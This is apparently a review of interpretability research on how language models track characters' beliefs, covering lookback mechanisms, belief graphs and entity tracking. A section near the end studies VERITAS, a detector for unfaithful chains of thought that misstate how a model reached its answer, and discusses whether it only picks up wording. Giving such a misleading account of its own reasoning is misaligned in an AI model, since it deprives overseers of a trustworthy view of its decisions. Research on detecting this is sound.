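Prakash and colleagues tried 15 models and analysed three that scored above 80% on both kinds of story: Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. Most of the smaller models did badly, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 31% when the story specified who could observe whom. Each patching experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly, so the results describe how these models succeed but give little evidence about why others fail.

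### How a lookback retrieves the answer

The mechanism relies on *ordering IDs*, markers in the activations that record whether a character, container or drink was the first or second of its kind in the story. Bob, the bottle and beer are each "first", while Carla, the cup and coffee are each "second".

In a *lookback*, the model places copies of the same marker on two tokens. The copy on the earlier token is an address, and it sits beside some useful information, the payload. The copy on the later token is a pointer. An attention head compares the two, giving the earlier token a weight proportional to:

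exp(q · k / √d)

The head computes q from the later token and k from the earlier one, and both have length d. If the pointer and address match, the weight is high and the head copies the payload to the later token.

For "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the steps in Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, are:

1. *Mark the names.* In layers 20 to 34, the activations for "Carla" and "cup" contain "second character" and "second container".
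2. *Bind them to the drink.* By layers 33 to 38, the token "coffee" has both markers as an address, with "second drink" as the payload.
3. *Retrieve the drink's marker.* The names in the question supply a pointer to the final token of the prompt. The pointer matches the address on "coffee", so the final token receives "second drink".
4. *Retrieve the word.* "Second drink" now acts as a pointer itself. Between layers 52 and 56, it retrieves the word "coffee".

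If this is right, the final token contains "second drink" for many layers before it contains "coffee". To test this, Prakash and colleagues used another story in which Carla and the cup come first and the drink in the cup is tea. They copied the final token's activation from that run into the original one. After layer 56, the copied activation changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story. Since "beer" is not the right answer to either prompt, the activation at those layers must have contained a position in the story and not yet a word.

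Their score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of cases in which the patched model gives the answer that the proposed algorithm predicts. It was 100% for the retrieved word. They plot it by layer for the other steps and base the layer ranges above on where it was highest.

One control supports the idea that the model copies each marker to two places. Swapping the markers on the names changed the answer only when the experimenters held the drinks' activations fixed. Otherwise both copies, the address and the pointer, changed together, so they still matched and led to the original drink.

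The other two models showed the same pattern. On BigToM, Llama-3-70B used similar layers, but the markers occupied different parts of the activations, so a readout built for the restaurant stories would probably not work there. Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM evidence preliminary.

### When one character sees another

Adding "Bob can observe Carla's actions" changes what Bob believes about the cup from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and colleagues propose that the model marks this sentence with a visibility ID, and that later tokens use a copy of the ID to retrieve information about Carla. They patched activations from a story where one character could see the other into one where that character couldn't.

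| Tokens patched | Layers where the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentences about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

From layers 24 to 31, patching either group alone failed. We would expect this during a lookback, because changing only the address or only the pointer means the two no longer match.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that this lookback retrieves Carla's ordering ID, but they call this speculation. In stories with three characters, all three models could answer when no character saw another, but none was reliable when the story specified who could see whom. The account is least certain about who saw what, which false-belief tasks mostly depend on.

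### The same story in a product update and a belief graph

A product update, which combines a belief state with an event, can produce the same answers for Bob. The starting state needs a world for each drink that the cup might contain. If Bob doesn't see Carla fill the cup, his arrows still lead to worlds with each of those drinks, so the answer is "unknown". If he sees her fill it, they lead only to worlds with coffee.

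The program adds "cup contains coffee" to Carla's belief graph, and to Bob's if it counts him as a witness. SymbolicToM finds witnesses through shared rooms, so it would probably count Bob, who works in the same restaurant, even when he can't see Carla, and would then wrongly answer "coffee".

| | Product update | Belief graph | Lookback |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system identifies a belief | By the worlds a person considers possible | By a graph with the person's name | By order of mention in the text |
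| When it finds the belief | After each event | After each sentence | When the question arrives |
| Whose beliefs it covers | Everyone's, at any depth | Everyone's, up to a set depth | Those in the question |

The belief graph is closer to a lookback in structure, since it also stores contents under a person and an object and looks them up. A lookback is timed more like HopTrace, whose program searches its records only after it receives a question. The timing matters because, in the restaurant stories, the information about who can see whom comes after both characters have acted. For a product update, a translator has to move that information to before Carla fills the cup, whereas the language model can retrieve it later.

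The restaurant questions are all first-order, so they don't test how a model handles nested beliefs such as "Mary thinks John thinks". You et al. examined nested questions in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. Their patching results suggest that information about each person goes from that person's name to the final token without passing through the other people's names. In DEL, by contrast, we follow Mary's arrows first and then John's.

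You et al. also blocked the models' access to one paragraph at a time. When a model answered correctly, blocking the paragraph with the decisive event lowered the answer's log-probability by 12 to 17, making it more than 100,000 times less likely. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shallower question. For these errors, blocking the paragraph that settled the shallower belief had the largest effect in 81% of cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen. This suggests that the models usually found a relevant event, but tracked beliefs through too few people.

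### When objects move

The restaurant stories also include no changes such as Mary moving the chocolate. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies texts in which someone puts objects into numbered boxes, removes them or moves them between boxes. The question is about the contents of one box.

In CodeLlama-13B, an older model, probes on the final token correctly identified whether a mentioned object was in the box in question almost 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Probes for which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Tang and colleagues also looked for earlier states of the box in earlier layers and didn't find them. They conclude that models collect the relevant statements in parallel once the question is clear, rather than updating a picture of the world after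 each event as a state trace does.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form. The 2021 success with beakers need not contradict it, since those probes used BART and T5, whose encoders process the whole text in both directions. Their representations of the words that introduce a beaker can therefore reflect what happens to it later.

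Tang and colleagues found that the models also handled removal differently from a program. When the jar is removed from Box 2, a program deletes the fact "the jar is in Box 2", but the models tag the jar in a way that suppresses it as an answer for any box. They used this to predict new kinds of error, found those errors in the models' answers, and partly fixed them by cancelling the tag.

### Comparing readouts with a written chain

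Internal evidence might also expose a chain of thought that misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, try to detect such chains with a method called VERITAS. It uses a Jacobian lens, which translates an activation from a middle layer into words that it makes the model more likely to write:

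J_ℓ = E[ Σ_{t′ ≥ t} ∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t} ]

The activation for token t at layer ℓ is h_{ℓ,t}. J_ℓ is the average effect of a small change to h_{ℓ,t} on the last layer, L, summed over token t and all later tokens. Multiplying h_{ℓ,t} by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual output step gives a probability for each word.

VERITAS compares faithful and unfaithful reasoning chains for the same question and finds the words, such as "provided" and "assess", that best match the difference in the model's activations. For a new chain, it measures how strongly the activations match these words at each layer and in each fifth of the chain, and how the match changes. A simple classifier then uses these measurements to label the chain faithful or unfaithful.

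Over five datasets, VERITAS averaged a balanced accuracy of 74.9% with Qwen3-4B and 73.7% with Llama-3.1-8B, about nine points above the best alternative in each case. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing would score 50%. VERITAS scored lowest on biomedical questions, at 62 to 64%, and highest on BonaFide, at 85 to 88%. BonaFide's chains all follow a misleading hint, and a chain counts as faithful if it mentions relying on the hint.

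But VERITAS mostly measures how one model processes a chain that another model wrote. Ten models wrote the BonaFide chains and four wrote the others. Wang and colleagues then fed the finished text to Qwen or Llama and recorded the activations, so most of the activations don't come from the computation that produced the chain. VERITAS may be detecting differences in wording, especially on BonaFide, where the labels depend on whether the text mentions the hint.

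A text classifier trained on the same labels would help test this. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), which predicts from activations whether a chain of thought will succeed, includes a BERT classifier with access only to the text as such a control. Wang and colleagues compare VERITAS with small language models acting as judges, but didn't train those judges on the labels.

VERITAS may still be useful for flagging suspicious chains. It kept 88 to 90% of its accuracy when Wang and colleagues moved it to a new dataset without retraining. However, it can't establish what caused an answer, because the experiments include no patching. None of the datasets tests beliefs, either.

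### Evidence about the translation step

When a solver answers "drawer", its derivation shows why that answer follows from the formalisation. It doesn't show how the model itself would track John's belief, which may involve order of mention and late retrieval instead of worlds and arrows. It also doesn't show how the model produced the formalisation. To write John's record, the model has to work out in its activations that he missed the move, before the solver starts.

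A basic test would be to change one detail of the story. If John stays in the room, his record should change from "drawer" to "table", while the chocolate's recorded location should stay the same. For causal evidence from inside the model, experimenters could run the model on both versions and copy the activations for John's exit from one run to the other as the model writes his record. If only the records that depend on his exit change, the translation is using that information in the right way.

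It would also help to withhold the question during translation, as HopTrace does, so that the model can't fit the formalisation to an answer.

The closest existing evidence comes from You and colleagues, who measured which story paragraphs each HopTrace record depended on. About half of the records depended on a single paragraph. When the final answer was right, the record the solver selected depended on the paragraph with the decisive event in 89% of cases, for both Gemma and Qwen. This suggests the models usually translated the relevant part of the story.

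However, the figure covers only correct answers. On questions designed to resist shortcuts, HopTrace answered 58% correctly with Gemma and 31% with Qwen. A record can also misstate who saw what even when it depends on the right paragraph.

No study appears to have patched a model's activations while it writes a belief record. Filling in "John: ___" is much like answering a question about John, so the model may use the same lookbacks for both. But Prakash and colleagues tested only short answers. A HopTrace record also has to specify who knew that John was watching, and their three-character experiments did not include stories in which one character could see another.
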